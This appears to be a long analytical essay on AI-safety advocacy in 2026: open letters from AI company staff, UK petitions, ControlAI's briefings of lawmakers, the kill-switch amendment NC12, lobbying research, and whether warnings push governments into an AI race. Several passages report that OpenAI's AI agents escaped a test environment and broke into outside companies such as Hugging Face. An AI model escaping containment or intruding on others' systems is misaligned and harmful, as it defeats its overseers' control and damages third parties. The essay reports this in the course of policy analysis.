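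The letter's wording was a compromise. thezvi thinks it was about as strong as it could be without losing signers, and that it kept them partly by avoiding the words "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown" and by not spelling out the danger. Nate Soares of MIRI went through it clause by clause and found it too soft. One of his objections was to the phrase "emerging risks", which readers could take to mean AI models that hack other companies, while signers might mean the end of humanity. thezvi agrees that the ambiguity was deliberate and thinks it was right. It probably was right for showing colleagues that they are not alone, but it also means that an official can't tell from the list how many signers fear extinction.

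Some news coverage also lost the letter's careful wording. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, noted that the signers had not asked any company to slow down at the moment, and quoted a policy expert who had talked to many of them and said they did not want a pause. But CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that they had urged the government to slow AI development. People who sign an open letter for its exact wording should expect some readers to know it only from headlines.

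The letter's effects are especially hard to isolate because it came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios also lists earlier shocks. In April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model could find security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades, and in June it called for a globally coordinated way to pause. These events worried officials directly, as well as the people who signed, so one would expect a flurry of political activity after the letter even if the letter did nothing.

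The break-in could explain much of what followed at least as well as the letter does. In September Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk backed him the same day. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, his two main reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown existing safeguards were insufficient. He had signed the letter, so he could hardly have learned of either danger from it, but he may have learned how many people at rival companies would support him.

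Some effects are easier to trace. On 5 August, researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, published Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which opens with the letter and proposes American rules they had spent most of a week working on. The group had already published a plan for an international slowdown, so the letter probably changed the timing of their work more than its direction. Later, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cited several groups that had worked on how the United States might pace AI. This work is useful progress towards the tools the signers asked for, though it came from researchers rather than the government they were addressing.

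The White House took a different approach. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes a voluntary accord of 29 September, in which companies promised internal controls and outside audits with no formal enforcement. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating several AI companies, also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. Company employees are the best-informed signers, but this concern makes them the easiest to accuse of self-interest.

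Congress may do more, but voters now give lawmakers a stronger reason to care about AI than any letter does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll from the November midterms in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

### Why most petitions stall

Any British citizen or UK resident, whatever their job, can sign a petition on the UK Parliament's website. The government replies to petitions that reach 10,000 signatures, and a committee considers for debate those that reach 100,000. Most petitions stay open for six months.

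Very few petitions attract many signatures. *Rapid Rise and Decay in Petition Signing* (Yasseri, Hale and Margetts, 2017) tracked 20,000 petitions hour by hour on an earlier version of the UK government's site. More than 99% failed to reach 10,000 signatures, and only about one in a thousand reached 100,000. In the paper's model, existing signers bring in new ones, so a petition with more signatures grows faster. The rate at which signers brought in others collapsed within about ten hours, and a petition's final outcome was almost settled after a day or two. An earlier study by the same three researchers, of more than 8,000 petitions on the Downing Street website, also found that first-day signatures helped to predict the final total. Neither study shows that extra early signatures cause later ones, because a popular cause will attract plenty of both.

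Petitions about existential risk from AI have done badly. Woolley's *Seek a global ban on superintelligence* had 63 signatures in June 2026. *Hold an urgent Citizens' Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*, a UK Parliament petition that cited Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction, closed with 85. Parliament's staff rejected *Prevent the development of artificial general super intelligence* and *Prioritise AI safety in response to the clear catastrophic and existential risks* before they opened for signing, because it was not clear what the government should do. Making a clear request is therefore a formal requirement for these petitions as well as good tactics.

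Pownall's petition, *Hold a UK-wide public consultation before further expansion of AI data centres*, opened on 26 October 2026 and passed 10,000 signatures within three days. By 22 November it had 28,882, and its pace had fallen from more than 3,000 a day to fewer than 800. To reach 100,000 before it closes in April, it needs about 460 a day from then on. Petitions tend to keep slowing down, so it may fall short even though its recent pace seems sufficient.

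The gap between 63 and 28,882 more likely arose because no organisation with a large mailing list promoted Woolley's petition than because hardly anyone in Britain worries about superintelligence. If a fifth of the people in the UK on ControlAI's mailing list signed the same petition, the government would have to reply. An official who looks up Woolley's total may not take the lack of promotion into account.

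A government reply to a petition may not achieve much. In February 2026, the UK government answered a petition to ban AI-made images, video and audio by saying that it was "focused on enabling the safe use of AI" and was taking steps against harms, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ban the use of AI for image, video and audio creation*. Anti Copying In Design (ACID), which campaigns for creators' rights, welcomed the 10,000 signatures on a petition about AI and copyright, but said in *Government Responds to Petition on AI to Protect Creators' Rights* that it would need 100,000 for anyone to take it seriously. Even 100,000 may not be enough. The New Arab's *Petition for probe into UK's role in Gaza gets 100k signatures* notes that Parliament's Petitions Committee can decline to hold a debate, and describes an earlier petition that passed 100,000 and still failed to get the inquiry it demanded.

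A parliamentary question can get a reply from the government with less effort than a petition. In December 2025, one question in the House of Lords received a written answer on superintelligence within two weeks. The minister said that the possibility of its development "must be taken seriously" and described the work of the UK's AI Security Institute, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records. Persuading one peer to ask a question therefore achieved about as much as 10,000 signatures would have, although a large petition would also have shown public support.

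### When nobody meets the demand

A failed petition or open letter might weaken the campaign behind it as well as waste time. Companies learned from the pause letter that little would happen if they ignored tens of thousands of people, including famous scientists. Lawmakers could draw the same lesson, and opponents can advertise it. Townhall's *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, celebrated the White House accord because Anthropic and OpenAI "didn't get their slowdown, and that's what matters". A campaign that keeps losing may struggle to recruit people, and officials may find it easier to ignore.

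Supporters reply that open letters work by making a subject respectable, whether or not anyone meets their demands. *Statement on AI Extinction*, which announced the Center for AI Safety's statement, expressed the hope that the statement would bring existential risk from AI further into the Overton window, the range of ideas people can discuss in public without seeming extreme. On this view, the fact that no lab paused in 2023 matters little if the letter made it easier to propose a slowdown later.

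Later letters attracted important signers, which should have been difficult if ignored letters mainly showed weakness. According to Axios, company co-founders and chief scientists now champion a cause that once belonged to sceptics and academics. So the pause letter's failure cannot have done lasting damage to recruitment, at least among insiders.

The case that the 2023 pause letter helped is weaker. AI systems became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, and one of them had just hacked its way out of a test, which could have changed the mood without any letter. The employees also asked for much less than the pause letter had, and they avoided the word "pause", which suggests that the word was still not respectable inside the companies. The 2023 letter may even have helped to discredit it. The Center for AI Safety's statement is more likely to have made extinction a respectable subject,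 since it asked for nothing that anyone could visibly refuse, and von der Leyen repeated it.

The weakness objection applies most to small petitions, because they have little to show except the number of signatures, and anyone can see that it is low. Someone who wants to help should probably sign a petition that an organisation is already promoting, ideally on its first day, rather than start another that may stop at 63 signatures. Adding one more ordinary signature to the 134,000 on the Statement on Superintelligence will do very little good or harm. A SpaceX engineer who signed "Pacing the Frontier", however, could change what outsiders believe about the company.

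## What meeting lawmakers achieves

Most of the parliamentarians who signed ControlAI's British campaign statement had met its staff first. About three people have been holding these meetings for two years, so Britain is the best test so far of what meetings about existential risk can achieve.

### From a cold email to a signature

ControlAI's campaign has five steps. Its staff write to parliamentarians they have never met, brief those who reply, ask them to sign a short statement, encourage signers to speak out publicly, and finally encourage them to act in Parliament, such as by asking a question or proposing an amendment. The group had no contacts in Parliament when it began, according to García Martínez in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She leads the briefings, and by February 2026 she had held more than 150 meetings. Of these, 140 were first briefings,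 and in 126 of them she spoke to a parliamentarian rather than only to staff.

The statement opens by saying that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It then says that specialised AI boosts growth while superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and urges Britain to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. Parliamentarians and staffers who saw it early on told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

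By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed in support of the campaign, which lgonza and a co-author say began 16 months earlier. Of these, 93 sit at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sit in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Among politicians who met campaigners and had not already backed the campaign, about 48.5% signed afterwards.

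That rate is high, but meetings might win over less than half of Parliament as a whole, because a politician who accepts an unknown group's invitation to discuss extinction is probably more worried than a colleague who ignores it. Meetings also can't account for every signature. ControlAI reports just over 160 meetings, which at that rate would produce about 78 signers even if each was with a different uncommitted politician. Emails brought in another 5 to 10. The remaining 40 or so signed for some other reason, perhaps because a colleague had. This fits García Martínez's account that supporters began introducing her to colleagues once 40 or 50 had signed.

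Three people working for 16 months put in four years of work, or about seven working days per signature. ControlAI had between 9 and 15 employees in all, and some of the others ran the email tools and worked with journalists, which probably helped. Counting everyone's time raises the figure to between 21 and 35 days per signature. Either figure seems like little work for a politician's public support, if the support leads to anything.

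García Martínez also wrote that the message was spreading "faster and faster", but the number of signatures was growing more slowly. The total passed 100 in about December 2025 and reached 125 five months later, a rate of about five a month, down from about eight a month in the first year. In late July, Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, still put it at "more than 125". Growth may have slowed because the easiest recruits had already signed, or because the staff had turned to getting signers to act.

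Some signers did act. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates in which peers raised the threat from superintelligence, one of them about an international moratorium. In a debate on 8 January, one peer urged the government to prevent the development of superintelligence on British soil and to champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). This went well beyond the campaign statement. But the peer described a lifelong interest in the subject and had first spoken about it in the Lords in their twenties, so ControlAI can hardly take credit for the peer's concern, though it may deserve credit for the occasion to voice it.

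The method seems to work in other countries too. Andrea (2026), ControlAI's founder, credits the group's work with a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. In Canada, one ControlAI staff member met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices in about the same time. American lawmakers are evidently harder to meet in person.

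### What became of the kill switch and the ban

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, took the campaign furthest. In March 2026 he and a cross-party group of MPs proposed new clause 12 (NC12), an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Sobel had drafted the amendment with ControlAI's help. As set out in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), it could give a minister the power to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or many lives.

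The minister would have to explain any such order to Parliament within seven days, and companies could challenge enforcement action in the High Court. Data centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills. The government would also report every six months on what could cause such an emergency, including superintelligence. In *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, ControlAI said it hoped the amendment would put the first definition of superintelligence into law.

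The Commons debated NC12 on 16 June. According to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network/Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Sobel argued for it and two other Labour MPs supported him, but he did not push it to a vote. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the bill already let the government order a regulated organisation to stop using an AI model and isolate it if national security was at risk. Narayan did not address the equipment or the drills, without which a shutdown order might come too late, but he agreed to meet Sobel and one of his supporters, Melanie Ward.

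Sobel probably lost little by avoiding a vote. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that MPs voted on three other amendments that day and rejected them all. The closest vote was 246 to 162. Reversing it would have required 43 MPs to switch sides, nearly as many as had signed ControlAI's statement. Some of those signers were in opposition and would probably have voted against the government anyway.

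In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed his own kill switch in the Lords with ControlAI's backing, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The government rejected it on the grounds that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if people could still use or develop it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report. This is a good objection to relying on a British kill switch for protection from superintelligence, but a weaker one to having a switch for an AI system that is attacking hospitals from a British data centre.

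On 8 September Sobel also introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drawn up to ban the development of superintelligence. It was a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP rather than the government. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law, because they lack parliamentary time and government support. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers would not back this one but were "exploring" narrower action on national security risks. Sobel wants Britain to put AI safety on the agenda when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, which would at least address the complaint that Britain can't do much alone.

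The government then proposed its own amendment to the cyber bill on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Ministers who reject a backbencher's amendment sometimes propose a milder one, so Sobel and Clement-Jones may have influenced it. But the government had other reasons to act. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes separate proposals from Lord Tarassenko to strengthen the UK's AI Security Institute, and attributes them to recent events such as the Hugging Face break-in. The government's amendment is also much weaker than what ControlAI had asked for, and investigating an incident is useful only if people are still able to learn from it afterwards.

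### Eight other campaigns

To judge whether 125 signatures was a lot, lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, chosen to vary in method, size and political setting. They looked at how many lawmakers each campaign recruited, how quickly it did so, how many staff it had, and what advantages it started with. They concluded that ControlAI was the fastest or close to it, with fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign, and they recommended giving it more money.

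Their declared ties to ControlAI aren't a reason to dismiss the comparison, but they are a reason to check it. Its main weakness is that ControlAI's total combines MPs, peers and members of the devolved legislatures, while several of the other totals consist mostly or entirely of MPs. Counting only MPs gives a different picture:

| Campaign | All lawmakers | MPs | Time taken | MPs per year | Staff on parliamentary work |
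|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 | about 3 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 246 | 192 | about 5.5 years | about 35 | 1 to 2 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 87 | about 12 months | about 87 | 3 to 5 |
| Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 412 | 3.5 years | about 118 | 10 to 20 |

On this count, ControlAI recruited MPs no faster than Zero Hour and less than half as fast as the People's Pledge. García Martínez says that she and her colleagues began asking for signatures in September 2024, three months earlier than lgonza and the co-author assume. With that start date, ControlAI's rate falls to just under 30 MPs a year. Zero Hour had fewer parliamentary staff than ControlAI, but it had help from more than 75,000 registered supporters.

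But ControlAI had the hardest subject. The People's Pledge began with 61% of the public already wanting a referendum on EU membership, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. When ControlAI began, only one sitting legislator anywhere in the world, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement about extinction from AI. Keeping pace with an established climate campaign from that starting point is an achievement, even if it isn't the record that lgonza and the co-author suggest. Peers' signatures also have some value, since both January debates took place in the Lords.

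Some campaigns ask lawmakers for more commitment than others. The 412 MPs who backed the Big Ask signed an early day motion, a routine way for MPs to record support for a cause. Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, counts more than 375 parliamentarians after 40 years, but they only joined parliamentary groups that it helps to run. lgonza and the co-author rate what ControlAI asks of lawmakers as "high", though "moderate" seems fairer. Signing a warning about extinction takes some nerve, but the signers only call on the government to keep its own promise and don't call for a ban, so a Labour MP could sign without opposing Labour policy.

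Campaigns also lose support when MPs who signed lose their seats. The Conservative Environment Network had a caucus of more than 130 MPs, and 49 remained after the 2024 election. ControlAI's supporters come from several parties, so one party's defeat is less likely to remove most of them.

### The ministers' other visitors

Most of the politicians ControlAI meets are backbench MPs and peers, but ministers decide what the government proposes. lgonza and a co-author went through official disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025 and found at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and other organisations that favour the technology, compared with about one with ControlAI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which then led on AI, industry had almost nine meetings for every one that other groups had. Google and its AI company DeepMind had 37 between them,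 more than the 28 for all the non-industry groups together.

The true imbalance could be larger, because the disclosures leave out special advisers, ordinary MPs and informal conversations. But the count covers a route that industry prefers and ControlAI hardly used. As lgonza and the co-author acknowledge, ministers are supposed to meet the industries they oversee. A minister who sees Google may be discussing a data centre or hospital software rather than hearing arguments against safety rules. The 530 meetings show whose concerns ministers hear most often, but not that industry blocked NC12, which the government may have opposed for the reasons it gave.

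### Whether access changes policy

If access reliably changed policy, industry's 530 meetings would be alarming and ControlAI's 160 encouraging. Research on lobbying gives some reason to doubt both.

Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer ran the most direct test, four field experiments in two American state legislatures, and detected no effect of lobbying on legislators. Constituents had more influence in Bergan's experiments. The four lobbying experiments could have missed a small effect, since even a study the size of Bergan's in Michigan could easily miss a shift of five or ten percentage points. But four studies are less likely than one to miss a large effect.

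One reason to expect more from ControlAI's briefings is that AI risk is new to some lawmakers. Lawmakers usually know roughly what they think about taxes or schools, so another visitor has little to add. Andrea reports that ControlAI often meets lawmakers who have never heard of the risks from superintelligence and leave as supporters. A first briefing may therefore be more likely to change someone's mind than a tenth. This advantage will shrink as AI becomes a familiar political issue, which was already happening by late 2026.

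*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington over four years. The side with more money did not win much more often. On most issues policy did not change, but when it did, it tended to change a lot.

A three-person group facing some of the richest companies in the world can take some comfort from this, but not too much. Money may predict success poorly partly because wealthy organisations often end up on both sides of an issue, and a ban on superintelligence has few wealthy supporters. Existing policy may also reflect earlier victories by the rich, who then only need to defend it. Britain has no binding rules aimed specifically at the most powerful AI systems, so opponents of such rules win if nothing changes. But if policy tends to change rarely and in large steps, years of meetings that seem to achieve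 nothing could still influence policy when an event like the Hugging Face break-in makes a government look for proposals.

Lobbyists also reply that experiments test the least valuable part of their work. A researcher can randomly decide who gets a visit about a bill this spring, but not who gets ten years of reliable advice. García Martínez makes a similar point with a story. She once declined an MP's offer of coffee because the meeting was already running late, and was dismayed when her colleague accepted. Her colleague explained afterwards that people who rush through their talking points look as if they want to sell something and leave.

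ControlAI's record partly supports this reply. The campaign's two most concrete results, NC12 and the bill to ban superintelligence, both came from working repeatedly with one MP. But at most about one in ten of García Martínez's meetings were follow-ups, so most were the kind of first contact that experiments can test.

Long relationships can also make lobbyists look more influential than they are. Politicians tend to stay in touch with people they already agree with, and Sobel might have campaigned on AI without any help. But even if ControlAI didn't shape his opinions, it probably helped him act on them. García Martínez says a British parliamentarian often has a team of only two to five people, who must cover everything from bus services to national security. Few such offices could draft a law on superintelligence by themselves.

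One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask what they could do about the danger, and she has since tried to bring up practical steps earlier. A volunteer who meets their own representative could ask them to put one question to a minister, then return in two months to discuss the answer. That comes closer to building a relationship than explaining the danger once and leaving.

### From signatures to laws

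Andrea writes that ControlAI has "proven that directly engaging democratic institutions on the extinction risk from superintelligence works". It works for collecting signatures and starting debates, but the outcomes that matter are laws and, beyond them, lower existential risk. The government has not supported either NC12 or the ban, so the campaign has achieved little in new law so far.

In ControlAI's plan, lawmakers who are aware of the risk push their governments to act, several of these governments form a coalition, and the coalition secures national bans and an international agreement with inspections and sanctions. ControlAI doesn't claim that signatures are enough to achieve this, but early signatures could be essential even if they change nothing by themselves. The plan can still fail at any later step, and two years of success at the first step is only weak evidence that the rest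 will succeed.

Better evidence is possible, at least for the early steps. ControlAI wants to expand to every G7 country, and a small team can't invite a whole parliament at once, so it could draw lots to decide which half of the members to invite first, then compare the two halves after six months. If a parliament had 650 members, a fifth of those invited accepted, and half of those then signed, about 32 of the first 325 would sign, and hardly any of the others. That difference would be easy to detect, and the same comparison would show whether invited members asked more questions or voted differently. Members of the two halves would talk to each other, which would make the effect look smaller than it was, but the comparison would still be more informative than a conversion rate.

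Nobody can run such an experiment on a law, because a country has only one government at a time. The evidence would have to come from tracing how the law came about. For the October amendment, it would help to know whether officials began drafting it before the Hugging Face break-in, whether they borrowed anything from NC12, and whether the promised meeting with Sobel and Ward changed the minister's mind. García Martínez herself names two outside causes of Parliament's growing interest, the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress. If ministers would have acted on those alone, the briefings made no difference to the law. Someone would also have to check whether the law made any company act more safely.

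It would also help to know what signers go on to ask for, because politicians who accept ControlAI's warning may draw different conclusions from it. Luciana Berger, a peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that success would mean formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails, and "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities". These goals are compatible if the money goes to the kind of specialised systems that ControlAI's statement praises, but signing the statement doesn't commit anyone to spending it that way.

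## Whether warnings make governments want the technology

Berger wants Britain to treat superintelligence as a threat and also to invest in AI of its own. Some people who fear AI worry about a stronger version of that response, in which officials learn that a technology could overpower humanity and decide that their country must have it first. The argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who warns that AI is dangerous also implies that it is powerful.
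2. Officials pay more attention to the power than to the danger.
3. They therefore pay for faster development, or remove whatever slows it down.
4. Faster development raises existential risk.

A warning that AI could take over the world implies that AI could become powerful, but this matters only if officials do not already know it. British ministers hear from the AI industry far more often than from campaigners, and companies presumably do not understate what their technology can do. A voter who writes to a minister about extinction therefore probably adds more to what the minister has heard about AI's dangers than about its power.

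The claim that officials pay more attention to AI's capabilities than to its dangers comes mostly from campaigners' own impressions. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, a forum post whose author wants governments to prevent unsafe superintelligence, predicts that intelligence agencies will hear points about capabilities "ten times louder" than points about danger. The author didn't measure this and called the post's reasoning "handwavy". The mechanism is plausible, though. If a campaigner asks for controls on computing power to keep criminals from getting AI models that hack everything, an intelligence officer might conclude that the agency needs such a model first. The author persuaded one group to change a web page that made a similar claim about hacking, partly out of concern that it might encourage investment in cyberattacks. The author has since changed their mind about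 some of the post but still thinks part of it is useful.

### Szilard's two attempts

The atomic bomb is the usual historical example, because the physicist Leo Szilard helped to start the American programme and later tried to stop the government from using the bomb. In 1939 he and Eugene Wigner, another refugee physicist, drafted a letter to President Roosevelt. Albert Einstein signed it, telling Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an official American history, Einstein believed that Germany was supporting uranium research and urged the United States to do the same. The economist Alexander Sachs presented the letter to Roosevelt on 11 October, and Roosevelt set up a committee to study uranium.

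Einstein asked for a research programme and got one, so his letter wasn't a warning that backfired. It shows that fear of a rival can persuade a government to pursue a weapon, but not that officials will misunderstand a request to hold back.

Historians also disagree about how much the letter mattered. The Nuclear Museum says there is "no doubt" that it was vital. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, doubts that much would have been different without it. Roosevelt had already heard about nuclear fission from others, and his Uranium Committee accomplished little. By early 1941 the committee had concluded that atomic bombs were possible in theory but unlikely any time soon, and it had not convinced the administrators of wartime science that the bombs were worth trying to build.

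The push came from Britain, where the MAUD Committee, the counterpart of the American committee, reported in July 1941 that a uranium bomb could be feasible in as little as two years. According to the encyclopedia article *S 1 Executive Committee*, the chairman of the American committee locked the British findings in a safe. Mark Oliphant, a physicist from Birmingham, came to the United States to make sure they were read, and won over Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime research. Roosevelt approved a plan to build a bomb on 9 October 1941, according to The Spokesman-Review, almost exactly two years after Sachs's visit.

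Wellerstein's account seems more convincing than the museum's, because the committee that Einstein's letter produced was close to giving up. The letter may still have saved some time by getting research under way. But the British story supports the race argument better than Einstein's letter. The MAUD Committee was set up because of a memorandum that two more refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote in March 1940. They calculated that a bomb might need only a few kilograms of uranium-235. They also warned that it would probably kill large numbers of civilians, which might make it unsuitable for Britain to use. Officials acted on the calculation, but the warning had no visible effect on the programme.

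So a believable estimate that a bomb was close and affordable persuaded governments more than a famous scientist's concern did. For AI, company heads and forecasters are best placed to supply such estimates, while someone who copies ControlAI's template into an email is not supplying one.

By the spring of 1945 Germany was about to surrender, and Szilard doubted that anyone still needed the bomb. Einstein helped him seek a meeting with Roosevelt, who died before it could take place (*How Albert Einstein Helped Blackmail President Roosevelt Over Manhattan Project Funding*). President Truman sent Szilard to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who was eager to use the weapon. In June Szilard helped write the Franck Report, which argued against dropping the bomb on Japan and predicted a nuclear arms race. The government classified it top secret. Other scientists, who had by then become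 senior government advisers, recommended immediate military use (CERN Courier). Szilard's July petition seems never to have reached Truman. It asked him not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and given Japan a chance to accept them (CounterPunch's *Einstein's Atomic Regrets* (2019)).

The two cases differ in too many ways to show that governments listen to scientists who offer them power and ignore those who counsel restraint. By July 1945 the government had spent about $2 billion on the project and was still at war with Japan. Szilard's final petition was dated 17 July, three weeks before Hiroshima, and he had no intermediary like Sachs to take it to the president. Any request to stop would have been unlikely to succeed at that point. If anything, this is a reason to warn governments about advanced AI before they have built it.

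The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, but it turned out to be wrong, as the German programme never came close to building one. The American programme continued even after Germany was out of the war, and Einstein later regretted his part in prompting it. People who tell officials that China is about to build superintelligence could make a similar mistake.

### Whether warnings created the AI companies

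A more recent version of the argument concerns the companies that now lead AI development. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and philosopher Nick Bostrom spent years warning that superintelligence could kill everyone. Most people who took them seriously concluded that nobody should build it yet, but a few decided they should build it themselves, and some of them founded companies.

There is some first-hand evidence that warnings can increase interest in the technology. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in building human-level AI, had helped DeepMind find funding, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman co-founded OpenAI, so his account of its origins deserves some weight, but he was also teasing one of his fiercest critics and may have exaggerated.

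Altman seems to have been motivated in 2015 by fear of a competitor as well as excitement. He told Musk in an email, which later emerged in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. Amodei and his colleagues later left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, partly because they thought they would be more careful. In both cases, people who believed AI was dangerous added another competitor.

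The race might have happened without the warnings. Neural networks had begun to beat other methods at recognising images by 2012, and Google was spending heavily on them before OpenAI existed. The warnings probably affected which companies lead today and perhaps brought the race forward by some years. They also inspired much of the research on how to control AI, which is why some people who blame the early warnings for the race still think they did more good than harm.

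The case is also an imperfect guide to what governments will do. A company needs a few ambitious founders and some investors, so a warning that leaves 99 listeners cautious and one excited can still lead someone to start a company. A legislature with the same mix of opinions would not fund a crash programme. But a president with broad national security powers doesn't need a majority to agree, and has far more resources than any founder.

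### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, explicitly called for an AI race. The first of the 32 recommendations in its annual report was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI at least as good as people across all cognitive domains, according to MeriTalk. *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024) reports that the commission also wanted Congress to give AI companies multiyear funding and contracts.

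The commission's proposal is good evidence that officials who believe in AGI can want it badly, but weaker evidence that warnings about extinction made them want it. The commission's job is to examine competition with China, so it would probably have favoured racing China to build any technology it thought decisive. Jacob Helberg, one of its members, defended the proposal by saying that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can shift the global balance of power, an argument that doesn't depend on anything Yudkowsky or Bostrom wrote.

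*Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published a few months earlier, is a likelier example of a harmful warning. In it, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner described serious dangers from superintelligence, but he also predicted that it would arrive within years and wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. Ivanka Trump recommended the series online. Like Einstein, Aschenbrenner told his readers about a weapon and a rival, and he wanted a national effort, so readers who came to support one had understood him correctly.

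A national race would probably raise existential risk, because developers who fear losing have less time to test their systems, and secrecy would keep outsiders from spotting mistakes. But a government project might also lower the risk by taking researchers and chips away from the leading companies, which would slow them down, or by protecting their models better from theft. Supporters of an American lead, including Amodei, argue that it would give careful developers time for safety work. That time helps only if developers use it, and Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model for AI research suggests that a leading company may not use much of it.

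### What different warnings change

A simple model helps to separate warnings that encourage a race from those that discourage one. Let *p* be the chance, in the eyes of officials, that their country would keep control of a superintelligence it built. Let *V* be the value of winning and *L* the loss if control failed. If staying out costs nothing, racing looks worthwhile when

*p* × *V* > (1 − *p*) × *L*.

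A warning about what AI could do for an army or a spy agency raises *V*. A warning that nobody knows how to control superintelligence lowers *p*. With made-up numbers, suppose that *L* is 3, *V* starts at 1 and officials start out 70% confident of keeping control:

| Warning | *p* | *V* | Expected gain | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Hold back |
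| About capability | 0.7 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | Race |
| About loss of control | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Hold back |
| About both | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Hold back |

In the last row, officials still hold back even though they have heard that AI is twice as valuable as they thought. Racing becomes more attractive only if the warning increases the value of winning by a larger factor than it reduces the odds of keeping control. Here the value doubles, while the odds fall from 7:3 to 1:1, a factor of about 2.3. A warning can also raise *L*, for instance if officials had imagined an expensive accident and learn that the campaigners mean extinction.

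The comparison with 1939 is weakest here, because Roosevelt had no reason to think that an atomic bomb would disobey its operators and pursue its own goals. Einstein's letter therefore made the bomb seem more valuable without making anyone less confident of controlling it. Campaigners who explain that people could lose control of advanced AI give officials a reason to hold back that Roosevelt did not have.

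The model has so far left out the rival, who was the whole point of Einstein's letter. Suppose officials think that if their country stays out, a rival will build superintelligence with probability *q*. The rival has the same chance *p* of controlling it, and its victory would cost them *D*. If it loses control, they suffer the loss *L* anyway. Racing then looks worthwhile when

*p* × (*V* + *q* × *D*) > (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*) × *L*.

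With *D* set at 2 in the last row of the table, officials now race if they think the rival has more than a 20% chance of going ahead. At *q* = 1 the right-hand side is zero, so they race however great the danger, as long as they see some chance of keeping control. They expect somebody to take the risk anyway and would rather be the ones who might win.

That is roughly what Altman wrote to Musk in 2015, and it limits what a warning about loss of control can achieve by itself. Officials also need some reason to believe that the rival might stop. The model makes racing look more attractive than it should, because it assumes that a racing country is sure to finish first and that its haste makes neither side less careful. It also leaves out agreements, which could reduce *q* for both countries. Officials do not decide by multiplying probabilities, and election spending and company lobbying may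 matter more than anything in the formula.

### The race in late 2026

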